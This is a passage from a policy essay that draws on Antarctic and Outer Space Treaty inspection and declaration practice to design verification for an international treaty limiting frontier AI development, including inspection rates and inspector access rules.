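Musto's *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* (2019) concludes that the Antarctic Treaty broadly influenced later agreements, but that regional differences limited what negotiators could copy. The Outer Space Treaty kept the wording of the bans but not the unrestricted inspections. In the seabed talks, the superpowers swapped roles. The Soviet Union wanted full demilitarization on the Antarctic pattern, while the United States insisted on banning only nuclear weapons, which it said would be easier to enforce. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 follows the American position and applies only beyond twelve miles from the coast.

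Latin American diplomats, who made their region free of nuclear weapons in 1967, were unimpressed by the comparison with Antarctica, a land "of eternal snow", because theirs was full of people. The Arctic has no treaty like Antarctica's. It includes Russian and American territory, and both countries' nuclear submarines have patrolled its waters for decades.

Maurel (2023), in *The Antarctic System, a Laboratory for International Inspection Regimes*, similarly concludes that Antarctic inspection, the part most relevant to AI, remains close to unique and that no later agreement adopted it in the same form. The United States asked for the same arrangement on the Moon, but the Soviet Union refused, which limits how far Antarctica can be cited as proof that rivals will open their sites to each other.

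### Did they give up anything they wanted?

Many historians and political scientists think the space treaty was easy to agree on because it banned things nobody wanted to do. Weapons in orbit were difficult to build and worked less well than missiles on land or in submarines. The historian Walter McDougall called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping space free of weapons. The *Chicago Tribune* observed at the time that there were no "wars of liberation" on Jupiter. The same doubt applies to Antarctica, because the Second World War had shown that military interests there were slight compared with those elsewhere. If this is right, both treaties were easy cases, and their success is weak evidence that similar limits would work for AI.

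The pattern in Musto's cases supports this view. Just as states treated the Moon and orbit differently, they accepted a complete ban in Antarctica, a partial one on the seabed and none in the Arctic. Governments gave up less in places that their armed forces already used more.

The best reply is that the value of these places was much less obvious beforehand. In 1959 the US Army drew up Project Horizon, a plan for a lunar base with a crew of up to twelve, and said construction could begin as early as 1964. The Army wanted the project to have the same priority as the Manhattan Project. It argued, among other things, that the Soviets might reach the Moon first and keep the Americans off. Buono's *Lunartics!* describes the scheme and concludes that political and ethical objections did as much to defeat such plans as cost and engineering. Rivals can race for a nearly worthless place if each is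 afraid of the other getting there, and a ban that both sides believe in removes that reason to go.

Both superpowers had also tested nuclear weapons in space. *The Cosmic Bomb*, another of Buono's chapters, counts five American tests there between 1958 and 1962 and four Soviet ones. The largest, Starfish Prime, released 1.4 megatons about 248 miles above the Pacific and left radiation that endangered satellites and future astronauts. The superpowers then gave up an active practice, but they did so in the test ban of 1963, three years before they negotiated the space treaty, and they could still test underground.

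Archival evidence could help decide between these readings. If records showed that a government cancelled a weapons programme with money, a workable design and strong military support in order to keep or obtain a treaty, that would be evidence of restraint. Project Horizon does not qualify, since it never got beyond a plan. The Soviet orbital missile is a better candidate because Moscow built it but never put a warhead in orbit, although McNamara thought the weapon's disadvantages far outweighed its advantages.

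The other kind of evidence is what states do when a place becomes more valuable. Antarctica has had one partial test. In 1988 the treaty states agreed on rules for mining there, but France and Australia refused to ratify them, and in 1991 the parties agreed to ban mining instead. The United States was the last to accept and had wanted the ban to expire. The ban shows restraint, since governments had thought mining worth regulating, but it is not strong evidence because Antarctic minerals would be extremely hard and expensive to extract. The Moon may provide a better test. A Finnish company has signed a contract worth up to $300 million for lunar helium-3, a gas it needs for cooling quantum computers, and launches are getting cheaper. If military bases on the Moon become useful and states still do not build them, the sceptics' case will be weaker.

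For now, the sceptics better explain why governments banned some activities and allowed others. Their conclusion that the treaties did nothing is less convincing, because even restraint that requires little sacrifice can prevent an expensive arms race driven by mutual suspicion.

### A ban by place and a ban by activity

The Antarctic ban covers everything south of 60 degrees south, a line that is easy to find on a map. Its drafters could use sweeping language because few people had a legitimate reason to do anything there that looked military. In orbit, states may do almost anything except station one class of weapon, so the scope of that rule depends on how the treaty describes the weapon and the stationing.

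Confinement would mostly ban an AI activity, with an exception for the isolated facility. A numerical limit on training compute would be clear, but developers could get around it, much as a missile that stops short of a full orbit gets around a ban on weapons in orbit. A developer might split one large training run into several smaller ones, or get more ability out of a finished model by running it for longer. Open-ended wording like that of Article I of the Antarctic Treaty would cover these tricks, but it would leave hospitals, banks and universities unsure whether their ordinary computing was legal.

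A sensible draft would probably include both a general prohibition on building superintelligence and fixed numerical thresholds for closer inspection. MIRI's proposed agreement already combines an outright ban with limits on training runs. The general prohibition would matter most in a dispute over a method the drafters had not imagined.

The Antarctic Treaty's freeze on territorial claims, in Article IV, is harder to copy. Governments could agree that joining an AI treaty does not settle who will eventually own or profit from advanced AI, which might make signing easier for a country that thinks it is behind. But Article IV works because a territorial claim is a legal position, which governments can freeze by agreement. An AI lead consists of chips, staff, model weights and know-how, all of which change during an agreement. If one country's permitted research moves faster, that country will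 be in a stronger position when the treaty ends, regardless of the treaty's terms. MIRI's proposed restrictions on research into better chips and training methods would reduce this problem, but would also ban a good deal of otherwise useful science.

### The incentives in 1959, 1967 and 2026

| | Antarctica, 1959 | Outer space, 1967 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money already committed | Stations and expeditions, which could continue | Moon and satellite programmes, which could continue | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year, some of it in work that a ban would stop |
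| Military gain from the forbidden activity | Slight, though Washington feared Soviet missiles there | Slight compared with missiles on land or at sea | Possibly decisive |
| Commercial gain from the forbidden activity | Distant and uncertain | Almost none | Potentially enormous |
| Who could do it | A few states | Two superpowers | A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, with others behind them |
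| Role of private firms | Minor | Mainly contractors to governments | Owners of most frontier models |

The first row may be the most important. In 1967 the United States was spending billions of dollars a year on space, and the treaty did not threaten the Apollo programme or any important military satellite. A limit on frontier AI, by contrast, would interrupt an existing business. The loss would be smaller than the total investment suggests, because chips that could no longer train the largest models could still run permitted ones. But investors have paid for the expectation of more capable systems, and a ban would take that expectation away.

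Private ownership also makes the politics harder. When Rusk and Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko negotiated the space treaty, the programmes it covered belonged to their governments or depended on them for money. An American president who agreed to confine AI development would have to impose the agreement on companies with shareholders, lawyers and allies in Congress. China's government has more direct control over its firms, so each side might reasonably doubt that the other would find it equally hard to comply.

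AI is closer to the space precedent in its number of major actors than people often assume. The Space Review counts only the United States and the Soviet Union as spacefaring states at the time of the space treaty, although France had launched a small satellite in 1965. Today, two governments have authority over most of the leading AI developers, so an agreement between them would cover much of frontier development, at least until cheaper methods let others catch up.

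Countries without a large AI industry have less leverage than the Antarctic claimants had. Seven of the twelve states at the Washington conference were claimants, and the Antarctic Treaty needed their signatures. A closer parallel may be Liberia, whose president, William Tubman, called in the 1960s for a moratorium on space exploration lasting up to ten years. He argued that poorer countries would share in the great powers' catastrophes without a say in their decisions. The space powers did not stop, but poorer countries won a promise in the first article of the Outer Space Treaty that exploration would be for the benefit of all countries.

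Self-protection, however, is a stronger incentive to agree on AI than it was to agree on Antarctica in 1959 or outer space in 1967. Hardly anyone thought a missile base in Antarctica would endanger the country that built it, while those who fear misaligned superintelligence think it would endanger its owner too. The Starfish Prime test is a small example of how such a danger can change a government's mind. Its radiation put American satellites at risk along with everyone else's, and within about a year both superpowers had agreed to stop such tests. But they had measured that radiation, whereas governments considering an AI treaty would have to act on a danger that they can so far only argue about.

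## The right to inspect and how an inspection is carried out

A government that limits its own AI work because it fears a shared danger will want to check that its rivals have done the same. In Antarctica, a Consultative Party can send its own observers to inspect without asking permission. The Outer Space Treaty grants a weaker right of inspection on the Moon, which apparently no state has ever used.

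### Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty

Each Consultative Party may appoint observers, the treaty's term for inspectors, who must be its own nationals. It sends their names to the other Consultative Parties and notifies them when an appointment ends. The treaty text that the British government published in 1961 gives the host no right to reject an observer. The inspecting state also doesn't have to suspect wrongdoing or give a reason for its visit.

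Countries that run a station without Consultative status must admit inspectors but cannot send any. According to the Australian Antarctic Program, Australian observers inspected Belarus's Mountain Evening Station on 27 January 2020. Belarus lacks Consultative status, so it has no right to inspect Australian stations.

Once named, observers have "complete freedom of access at any time" to all of Antarctica, including every station, installation and piece of equipment. They may inspect ships and aircraft only where these load or unload cargo or people. Ships on the high seas are therefore exempt, but anything bulky that a state brings ashore can still be inspected.

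Consultative Parties may also observe any area from the air at any time. Australia used this right in 2010 to look at Molodezhnaya, a Russian station that nobody had inspected on the ground since 1983. Australian observers visited the station in early 2020.

Under Article VIII, inspectors and the staff who accompany them answer only to the courts of their own country for anything they do in Antarctica as part of their duties. Without this rule, a state that claims part of Antarctica could arrest a foreign inspector there under its own law.

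Article IX requires observers' reports to go to all the Consultative Parties, so every state with a vote learns what the inspectors found. It also lets states use their inspection rights from the day the treaty comes into force, whether or not the parties have agreed on detailed procedures. Without this second provision, a reluctant government could have accepted inspections in principle and then delayed them for years by arguing about the procedures.

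Article VII does not mention interviewing staff, reading records or taking samples. The *Antarctic Inspection Checklists*, a set of guidelines for observers, describe the purpose of an inspection as verifying "through observation" and call for reports that clearly identify what the team observed. An Antarctic inspection therefore consists mostly of careful observation by knowledgeable people.

### Why the United States wanted to inspect alone

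During the treaty negotiations, the United States insisted on the right to send its own inspection teams. CSIS traces this to the trouble the United States had with multinational inspections during the Korean War. That trouble most likely came from the commission that supervised the 1953 armistice. Its members were Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia, and with two from each side of the Cold War, it could easily deadlock.

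A state that inspects alone can choose where to go and what to report without a partner's agreement. But it pays the whole cost, and other governments may dismiss its findings as partisan. The treaty also allows joint inspections, and Britain has carried out seven with various countries.

New Zealand made the first inspection in 1963, at two stations belonging to its ally, the United States. The United States toured stations in 1964, including two Soviet ones. Secretary of State Dean Rusk reminded his inspectors that every state active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative there, and that American policy was to keep relations that way. The United States also published its findings. According to CSIS, it hoped to show the Soviet Union that inspections did not have to be hostile.

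The Soviet Union made little use of its own right to inspect, probably because it opposed inspections in general. But it did let Americans inspect its Antarctic stations, which is the most useful fact here for AI because the Soviet government was then refusing to allow foreign inspectors on its own territory.

### Visits to the Moon

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens all "stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles" on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other parties. This right is broader than the Antarctic one in one respect, because any party may send visitors, even one with no space programme.

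The right to inspect is much narrower under the Outer Space Treaty. Article XII does not apply in orbit, so no state has a right to look inside another's satellite to check that it carries no nuclear weapon. The closest provision is Article X, which requires states to consider requests to observe the flight of one another's space objects. The treaty leaves the conditions for observation to the states concerned, according to the text on the US Federal Aviation Administration's website.

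Visitors to a Moon base must give "reasonable advance notice", so that the two sides can consult, take safety precautions and avoid disrupting normal work. Caution is justified because a failed seal could kill everyone inside. But the article does not define "reasonable" or limit how long consultations can take, so a host with something to hide could prolong them. The article also uses the word "visit" and never "inspection".

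Access is also "on a basis of reciprocity", so a government that keeps others out of its base cannot insist on entering theirs. What a country without a base could offer in return is less clear. The later Moon Agreement dropped the reciprocity condition, as the Space Studies Institute noted when the agreement was still a proposal. Some critics complained that this would give foreign governments more right to inspect American facilities. The United States, the Soviet Union and China did not join the agreement.

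No state appears ever to have used Article XII. The Moon bases imagined in the 1960s were never built, as Inverse points out, so there has been no staffed station to visit. Smith's legal commentary in *Artículo XII* turns to "analogous" cases for practice under the article. Apollo 12's astronauts walked to an older probe, Surveyor 3, in 1969, but both craft were American. Article XII is therefore evidence that the superpowers were willing to agree to inspection by appointment in 1967, but not that such inspection works.

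### The Ross Sea, February 2020

The American inspection of February 2020 illustrates how Article VII works in practice. William Muntean, who led the team, later described the inspection in detail for CSIS, though he is not a neutral judge of its success.

In December 2019, the United States sent the other parties the inspectors' names and agencies, but did not say where the team was going or what it wanted to find out. The team combined national security specialists from the State Department and the Coast Guard with experts on polar operations and the environment from two scientific agencies. Any member could gather information on any subject. Before leaving, the team studied what the other countries had declared about their stations.

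A U.S. government team travelled to its inspections in Antarctica on an American icebreaker, the Polar Star, according to HSToday's *U.S. Government Team Conducts Inspections in Antarctica* (2020). Because the ship was American, the team did not have to reveal its plans by asking another government for transport. It did not inform New Zealand either, although New Zealand claims the territory the team was visiting.

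The inspectors gave the three stations notice about 36 hours before reaching the first site. The treaty does not require notice, but Muntean calls it a customary courtesy, which reduces disruption to a station's work and the risk of a transport accident.

Over five days, the team visited three stations (South Korea's Jang Bogo, Italy's Mario Zucchelli and one that China was still building on Inexpressible Island), a runway Italy was building, and an area under special environmental protection. The team entered the protected area, taking care not to harm its ecology, to make the point that a state cannot keep inspectors out of a place by having it declared a nature reserve.

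The inspectors had full access to all three stations. They found no weapons, explosives or military equipment, and no breach of the rule on peaceful use. The Italian and South Korean stations had military personnel, which the treaty allows if their work is peaceful. The section after next discusses the harder question of whether inspectors can tell peaceful equipment from military equipment.

Much of the visit had little to do with arms control. The Americans were interested in the Italian runway because aircraft might land there when bad weather closed McMurdo, their base 200 miles away. They also urged the Chinese station to keep in closer touch with its neighbours, since McMurdo would otherwise have to divert people and equipment to help in an emergency. This practical business probably makes inspectors more welcome, because the host also benefits.

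The inspectors also "strongly encouraged" China to submit the final environmental evaluation it owed for the new station. China completed it in October 2021, four years after construction started. This is modest evidence that an inspection can get results without any power to punish, but it was a small concession and China might have made it anyway.

The surprise may have been limited, because Australian observers had inspected the Chinese site on 5 January, about five weeks earlier, so its staff already knew of foreign interest. Both teams saw the station under construction. It did not open until February 2024, and the next American inspection went to another part of the continent.

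### The Larsemann Hills, January 2026

That inspection took place on 16–20 January 2026. American officials visited Australia's Davis and Law stations, China's Zhongshan, India's Bharati and Russia's Progress. *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (Muntean, 2026) describes it as a surprise inspection and the first by the United States since 2020. The choice of stations was practical because Law, Zhongshan, Bharati and Progress all lie in or near the Larsemann Hills, a region described in CSIS's *What Can the United States Do*. Including an ally and a friendly country also made it harder for China or Russia to complain that Washington had singled them out.

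The State Department said that the inspection reflected its commitment to ensuring compliance with the treaty system, including the bans on military activity and mining. Alexander Gray, a former White House official, told *Pole to Pole*, from Newsweek's China Decoded, that the administration believed China was militarising some of its bases. Without offering evidence, he said it also believed that undeclared soldiers, and probably intelligence officers, were working there.

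The United States reported on the inspection to the treaty meeting in Hiroshima that May. According to the meeting's communiqué, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the parties welcomed the report. The communiqué mentions no violation, but this is weak evidence that the inspectors found nothing wrong, because communiqués tend to leave out disputes. The inspection is better evidence that the right of access still works, because American officials visited a Chinese and a Russian station at a time of poor relations and the parties welcomed their report.

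Muntean argues that the inspection shows the treaty's value as a deterrent. That may be true, but proving it would take an example of a government that wanted to break the rules and held back for fear of inspectors.

### Who should inspect an AI facility

Antarctic Treaty states inspect one another, as do the parties to most treaties between two countries. Treaties with more parties often use an international body instead. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala University, June 2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari ask which arrangement would suit AI, using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties agreed between 1959 and 2015.

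Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that the parties to two-state treaties act as the inspectors 95 percent of the time. Treaties among many states use inspectors from an international organisation 47.4 percent of the time, about ten times the rate in two-state treaties. The researchers see this as strong precedent for international inspectors in a multilateral AI treaty. The precedent looks weaker than that, because treaties among many states use other arrangements slightly more than half the time. The figures also come from a small set of treaties, and they don't show whether the arrangements negotiators chose worked.

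Inspectors from a rival country have the strongest motive to look closely. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Continuous monitoring like this is a better model for an isolated AI facility than a five-day Antarctic tour, because a training run can last for months and a visitor would see only a few days of it.

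Inspectors from a rival country would also learn from what they saw. Members of the Antarctic Treaty agree to share their scientific results, so a visiting inspector has few secrets to steal. An American inspector in a Chinese AI facility might come home with a training method worth billions of dollars, and the Chinese government would know that when it decided how much access to allow.

Rivals can also inspect together. In January 2012, the United States and Russia sent a joint team to Antarctica, led by their foreign ministries. The U.S. Department of State (2012) called it the first joint inspection by either country. They carried out another that December. Both took place during the "reset", a short period of better relations, which suggests that joint inspections are among the first forms of cooperation to end when relations worsen. Even so, CSIS has suggested that the United States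 and China try one in Antarctica.

For AI, a joint American and Chinese team would make most sense in third countries. A large data centre in the Persian Gulf, for instance, could worry both governments, and each would want to know that the other was not secretly using it. A joint team would help much less when the two powers want to check each other, because both have to agree to the visit. MIRI's draft treaty has this weakness, since its two-member council must approve short-notice inspections.

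An international inspectorate can carry out more inspections than states could easily arrange among themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. They propose a new organisation similar to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. It would rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

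Under the plan, certain anomalies in computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, because states have tended not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally. The idea is clever, but governments would still have to agree on what counts as an anomaly. The threshold would need to be low enough to catch a careful cheat, but high enough that inspectors do not spend their time on faulty meters.

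Antarctica suggests a simpler solution to the same problem, which is to make inspections so routine that nobody takes one as an accusation. New Zealand began this practice well in 1963 by inspecting the stations of its ally, the United States. British inspectors could set a similar tone by visiting an American AI facility before any Chinese inspectors do.

The choice between national inspectors and an international inspectorate probably depends on who signs. If the first agreement covers only the United States and China, each will want its own people inside the other's facilities, and an international body would add little except delay. An inspectorate becomes more useful as more countries join, because smaller states would have no other realistic way to check on the large ones. The two powers could still keep a right to send their own teams when they doubted the inspectorate's findings,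 which would give the United States the safeguard it demanded in 1959.

### Access rules that could carry over

The most valuable rule to copy from Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty is that inspections don't require a vote. The rule that inspection rights apply from the first day is nearly as valuable, because a reluctant government could otherwise delay inspections by arguing over the technical details of AI monitoring.

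Telling the other parties who the inspectors are but not where they are going would work well for ordinary data centres, because there are many of them. It would do little for isolated AI facilities, which would be few and in known locations. Inspectors there would have to withhold other details, such as the date of their visit and which machines they planned to examine.

Even the customary 36 hours' warning would be too long for a data centre. Its operator can stop a forbidden training run in seconds and delete the records soon afterwards, whereas a station crew cannot hide a runway in 36 hours. Either inspectors would have to live at the site, as they did at Votkinsk, or the machines would need to keep logs that the operator could not alter.

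Isolation makes surprise inspections even harder. The Americans reached the Ross Sea in their own icebreaker, but if the host government runs the only boat or aircraft to an island laboratory, it will always know when inspectors are coming and can find reasons to delay them. An isolated site therefore strengthens the case for resident inspectors.

The counterpart to the Antarctic rule on inspecting ships and aircraft at loading points would be a right to check whatever enters or leaves an AI facility. In Antarctica the main worry is what people bring in, but inspectors at the facility would have to check what leaves at least as closely, because someone could carry out the weights of a forbidden model on a storage drive.

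Complete freedom of access would need the most changes. Inspectors who could open any file could also copy the weights, so a visit could let dangerous AI out of the facility. A workable compromise might let inspectors enter every room but examine sensitive files only on machines that stay in the building, and take away only a report in an agreed form. Hosts would probably also insist on searching inspectors as they left and on some right to refuse particular inspectors, a right Antarctic hosts do not have. A host that could refuse without limit could keep out every competent inspector, so the treaty would have to cap the number of refusals.

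Inspectors need legal protection, because a host could otherwise arrest them for espionage whenever they found something embarrassing. In Antarctica, their home country's courts deal with any misconduct. That would be less reassuring to the host of an AI facility, because the inspectors' home government might welcome the theft of a rival's model. Giving inspectors immunity from arrest and hosts the right to expel them would protect both sides better, provided that the host had to admit a replacement quickly.

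Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty is a less useful model. Its requirement of reciprocity would suit two powers with similar facilities, but one refusal could halt all inspections, and countries without a facility might have no right to inspect. Hosts will certainly ask for advance notice on safety grounds, which the Soviet Union and the United States accepted for the Moon. An AI treaty could allow notice for real hazards, but it should set a maximum delay in minutes or hours.

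### What the inspectors would need

The 2020 team could do its job with diplomats, coast guards and polar scientists, because a competent person can recognise a rifle or a stock of explosives. A team inspecting an AI facility would need people who had trained large models, along with specialists in chips and computer security. It would also need powers that Article VII does not mention, especially the power to read code and logs and to question staff.

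Those specialists would also have to judge whether a model's abilities were dangerous, because finding AI chips would not prove a violation. The host's experts could honestly disagree with that judgement. By contrast, Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, so a chemical weapons inspector who finds it has found a violation.

AI inspectors could not rely on visual inspection as Antarctic inspectors can. A row of chips looks the same whatever it is computing, and a control room screen shows whatever the operator's software sends to it. They would therefore need their own measuring equipment, or equipment that both sides had examined and neither could secretly change.

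Recruiting such people would be expensive. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000–3 million. Governments could afford to match that, since two hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, far less than companies spend on AI. Inspectors' departures would be a harder problem. The chemical weapons organisation limits its staff to seven years and already loses experienced people as a result. AI companies would want to hire inspectors who left after seven years, partly because of what they had seen at competitors.

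Inspectors would also have to keep changing their methods. The 1997 chemical weapons procedures still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months. A body that works by consensus, like the Antarctic meeting, could not revise its rules that often, so an AI treaty would have to let its technical staff update the inspection methods within limits that governments had set in advance.

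## How much inspections and declarations have covered

Members of the Antarctic Treaty have together used their right of inspection about once a year. CSIS counts 60 inspections from 1961 to February 2020. Australia inspected again in December 2023 and the United States in January 2026, bringing the total to at least 62.

These figures count expeditions, each of which may visit many places, but some other figures count the places. For the 2019–20 season, CSIS counts two inspections, one by Australia and one by the United States. The Lowy Institute counts 11, because it includes every station, protected area and runway that the two teams visited. Another figure in circulation, 386 inspections since 1962, almost certainly counts places too. It is consistent with the treaty meeting's list, reproduced in *Inspections Under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty*, which has 37 expeditions up to 2001.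 The bases and ships they visited add up to 237, excluding a Soviet expedition in 1988 for which the list has no details.

Sources disagree about the number of American inspections even when they count expeditions. Muntean counted 17 by February 2020 in the CSIS paper, but later called the January 2026 inspection the sixteenth. That matches The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), which counts 15 up to that year. Published lists show 11 American inspections by 2001, four more between 2005 and 2013, and one in 2020, which makes 16 before 2026. The official count may omit the 2005 inspection, which was of a protected area. That would explain only one of the two extra inspections in the CSIS count.

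### Who inspects, and where

The United States has made the most expeditions by any of these counts, but Britain has visited the most sites. According to CSIS, British inspectors visited 138 sites on eight expeditions, or about 17 each time. The first 11 American expeditions averaged fewer than eight sites. Britain mostly inspects the part of Antarctica it claims, where many countries have stations close together, and has gone outside it only twice. Argentina and Chile have never inspected outside their claims. CSIS suggests that claimants focus on these areas because they know them, can reach them, and want to know what other countries are doing on "their" land.

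China has inspected twice, in 1990 and 2015, although it now has five stations. The Soviet Union made no inspections until 1988, then visited 15 sites belonging to 12 countries in 1989. That year was the busiest on the list up to 2001, with five expeditions visiting 43 sites. The only expedition between 1967 and 1975 was an American visit to four stations in 1971.

Coverage therefore depends on which governments have the ships, the money and the interest in a given year. It depends less on a few countries than it once did, since 12 took part in inspections in the first three decades and 22 in the next three. But no one is responsible for making sure that every station gets a visit. The 1991 environmental protocol to the treaty lets the annual Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting appoint its own inspectors, who could fill the gaps. France pointed out in the meeting's *Report of the Intersessional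 Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017) that it had never done so.

An AI treaty should ensure that every facility is inspected. It could set a minimum number of visits to each one and choose the dates at random, while letting each government make extra visits wherever it had suspicions.

### Stations that waited decades

Russia's Molodezhnaya went 37 years between inspections on the ground, and other stations have also gone decades. France's Dumont d'Urville was not inspected between 1995 and 2023, according to the Australian Antarctic Program. Vostok, a Russian station deep in the interior, appears only once in the list to 2001, for a 1964 inspection, and Australian inspectors went there in 2011. By contrast, Russia's Bellingshausen station had at least nine inspections between 1975 and 2001. It is on King George Island, just off the Antarctic Peninsula, close to several other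 countries' stations.

The 2017 report lists more than 30 facilities that no one had inspected since 1998, at least 20 of them stations. No one had ever inspected Russia's Progress, a year-round station that opened in 1989, or China's Kunlun, a summer station that opened in 2009 on the high inland ice. American inspectors visited Progress in January 2026.

The list makes inspection coverage look worse than it is, because it includes small summer camps and stations that have stood empty for years. Australia argued that governments should focus their limited resources on inspecting major facilities, especially those that could do more environmental damage. This is reasonable for protecting the environment but riskier for arms control, because a government could hide prohibited activity at small or apparently disused sites if inspectors routinely skipped them.

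Press and McGee blame the gaps largely on the cost and difficulty of travel, and suggest more inspection from the air. Travel would be a much smaller problem for AI inspections, since most data centres are near roads and airports, but there would be a shortage of inspectors who can understand what the machines are doing.

There is no sign that anything was hidden at the neglected stations. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* found that all six sites its team visited, including Molodezhnaya, complied with the treaty. That is evidence of compliance in 2020, but it cannot rule out a violation that began and ended in the preceding 37 years.

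### From missiles to waste water

The focus of inspections has also changed. The original aim was to stop either superpower from militarising its stations, especially with ballistic missiles, according to *Failing to learn from inspections* (2015), an editorial in *Antarctic Science*. That aim is still valid, but inspectors have concentrated on the environment since the 1991 environmental protocol.

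The change is visible in the checklist for stations that the treaty meeting adopted in 1995. Of its 21 headings, one covers firearms and explosives and another covers military support. The military support heading has two items, while the one on waste management has 15, including items on batteries, sewage and fuel drums. Inspectors may use the list as they like, so a team can still look for weapons. But recent inspections paid less attention to arms than their number suggests. As of early 2024, CSIS counted two American inspections since 2013, and only one of those teams included national security officials.

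Environmental checks may have helped keep the Antarctic right of inspection in use after the fear of missiles faded, by giving governments a reason to keep sending teams and hosts a reason to welcome them. Inspectors at an AI facility could similarly check fire safety or energy use, as long as the treaty counted those visits separately. Otherwise a government could cite a long record of inspections even if nobody had examined a training run.

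### What states declare

Declarations can cover places that inspectors never reach. Under the treaty text in the handbook *The Antarctic Treaty System*, states must give advance notice of their own expeditions, their citizens' private expeditions, and any expedition that sets out from their territory. If a German ship sails to Antarctica from Chile, both countries should report it, so if one fails to, the other's report can reveal the omission.

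Governments also have a duty under a separate article to share their plans for scientific research. This duty is weaker because it applies only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable".

For decades, governments exchanged this information through diplomatic notes. In 2012 they agreed to use the Electronic Information Exchange System (EIES), a website run by the treaty's secretariat, and to report some things the treaty does not mention, such as research rockets. CSIS describes the system as failing. By the 2023 treaty meeting, only 10 of the 29 Consultative Parties had filed an annual report in each of the previous ten years. The number of parties filing had fallen by 20 percent over that time, and the reports they filed usually left out some topics.

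The worst gap is in reporting on military personnel and equipment, the information that matters most for demilitarization. The treaty requires parties to report it, but CSIS, citing the secretariat, says almost none ever do. Some countries may have nothing to report, so an empty entry does not prove a breach, but a reader of the EIES cannot tell those countries from ones that did not fill in the form.

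China filed no reports between 2017 and 2022, then filed for the next two seasons. It began building its station on Inexpressible Island in 2017, so the gap covers the first years of construction. Australian and American inspectors visited the site in early 2020, which made up for some of the missing information. China is the most important of the countries that failed to report regularly, but 18 other Consultative Parties also missed at least one year.

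In May 2026 the treaty meeting in Hiroshima adopted a resolution that, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, recommends that governments "redouble efforts" to use the EIES. The ministry's summary mentions no deadline or penalty. The resolution mostly repeats what the treaty has required of governments since 1961, and there is little reason to expect a reminder to be enough.

An AI treaty could do better in several ways. A missing declaration could automatically lead to an inspection, which would give governments a reason to file. Chip suppliers and data centre owners could report separately, as the departure country and the expedition's own country do in Antarctica, and monitors could compare both reports with a register of chips. Electricity meters and other instruments could send readings without an official having to write a report. Annual declarations would be too slow for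 a facility that can start and finish a large training run between one report and the next.

### The register of space objects

The Outer Space Treaty has a similar but weaker reporting rule. Under Article XI, states agree to inform the United Nations Secretary-General, the public and scientists about the nature, conduct, locations and results of their activities in space. They need only report as far as they find feasible and practicable, the same qualification that applies to the Antarctic rule on research plans. Article XI does not require notice before a launch.

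The Registration Convention, a separate agreement in force since 1976, is more precise. For each object it launches, a state must give the UN a name or number, the date and place of launch, the basic features of the orbit and the object's general function. It must do this "as soon as practicable", which sets no deadline, and states usually report some time after the launch.

States have registered nearly nine in ten of the objects they have launched, according to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs. That is a much better record than the EIES has. One likely reason is that other countries can see a launch and track the object afterwards, so leaving it off the register hides little. Owners also have a reason to register an object, because registration helps establish which state is responsible for it.

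The space register has many entries, but they contain little information. "General function" can mean almost anything, and the United States has listed military satellites under a broad heading for practical uses such as weather and communications. This is legal, but it doesn't show what the satellites do. An AI register that required a data centre's general function would probably fill up with entries for "cloud services". Operators would need to report facts that someone could check, such as the number and type of chips, the power supply and the size of the largest training run.

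### The chance of a visit

The Antarctic figures allow a rough estimate of how likely a given station is to be inspected. If visits come at random, at an average rate of *r* per station per year, the chance of no visit in *t* years is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one visit is then 1 − e^(−rt).

Two sets of figures give similar values for *r*. The 237 visits from 1963 to 2001 average about six a year. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Australia conducts treaty inspection of Antarctic stations* counts 76 stations in 2020, 40 of them open all year, and dividing six by 76 gives an *r* of 0.08. This estimate is rough because there were fewer stations in the early decades and some visits were to ships and huts. The *Antarctic Science* editorial reports that inspectors reached over 50 stations in about ten years. If 50 of the 76 stations had a visit in that time, *r*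 was about 0.11.

A rate of about 0.1, or one visit every ten years, is therefore fair for the longer record but high for recent years. Australian inspectors visited two stations in 2023 and American inspectors visited five in 2026, a total of seven in almost seven years. Unless inspections by other countries raised it, the rate since early 2020 has been below 0.02.

| Visits per site per year | Chance of a visit within 30 days | Within one year | Within three years |
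|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Antarctica, long-run average) | 0.8% | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 8% | 63% | 95% |
| 2.3 (nuclear inspections, roughly) | 17% | 90% | Over 99% |
| 12 | 63% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 36 | 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The figure for nuclear inspections is the International Atomic Energy Agency's roughly 3,000 verification activities a year divided by the 1,300 facilities it covers, counting each activity as one visit.

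For a 95 percent chance of a visit, *r* times *t* has to be about 3. At the Antarctic rate, that takes 30 years. To reach the same chance within 30 days, inspectors would have to make about 36 visits a year to each site, or 365 times as many as in Antarctica. A fixed monthly schedule would guarantee a visit about every 30 days with only 12 visits a year, but the host would know when to expect inspectors.

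### What the formula leaves out

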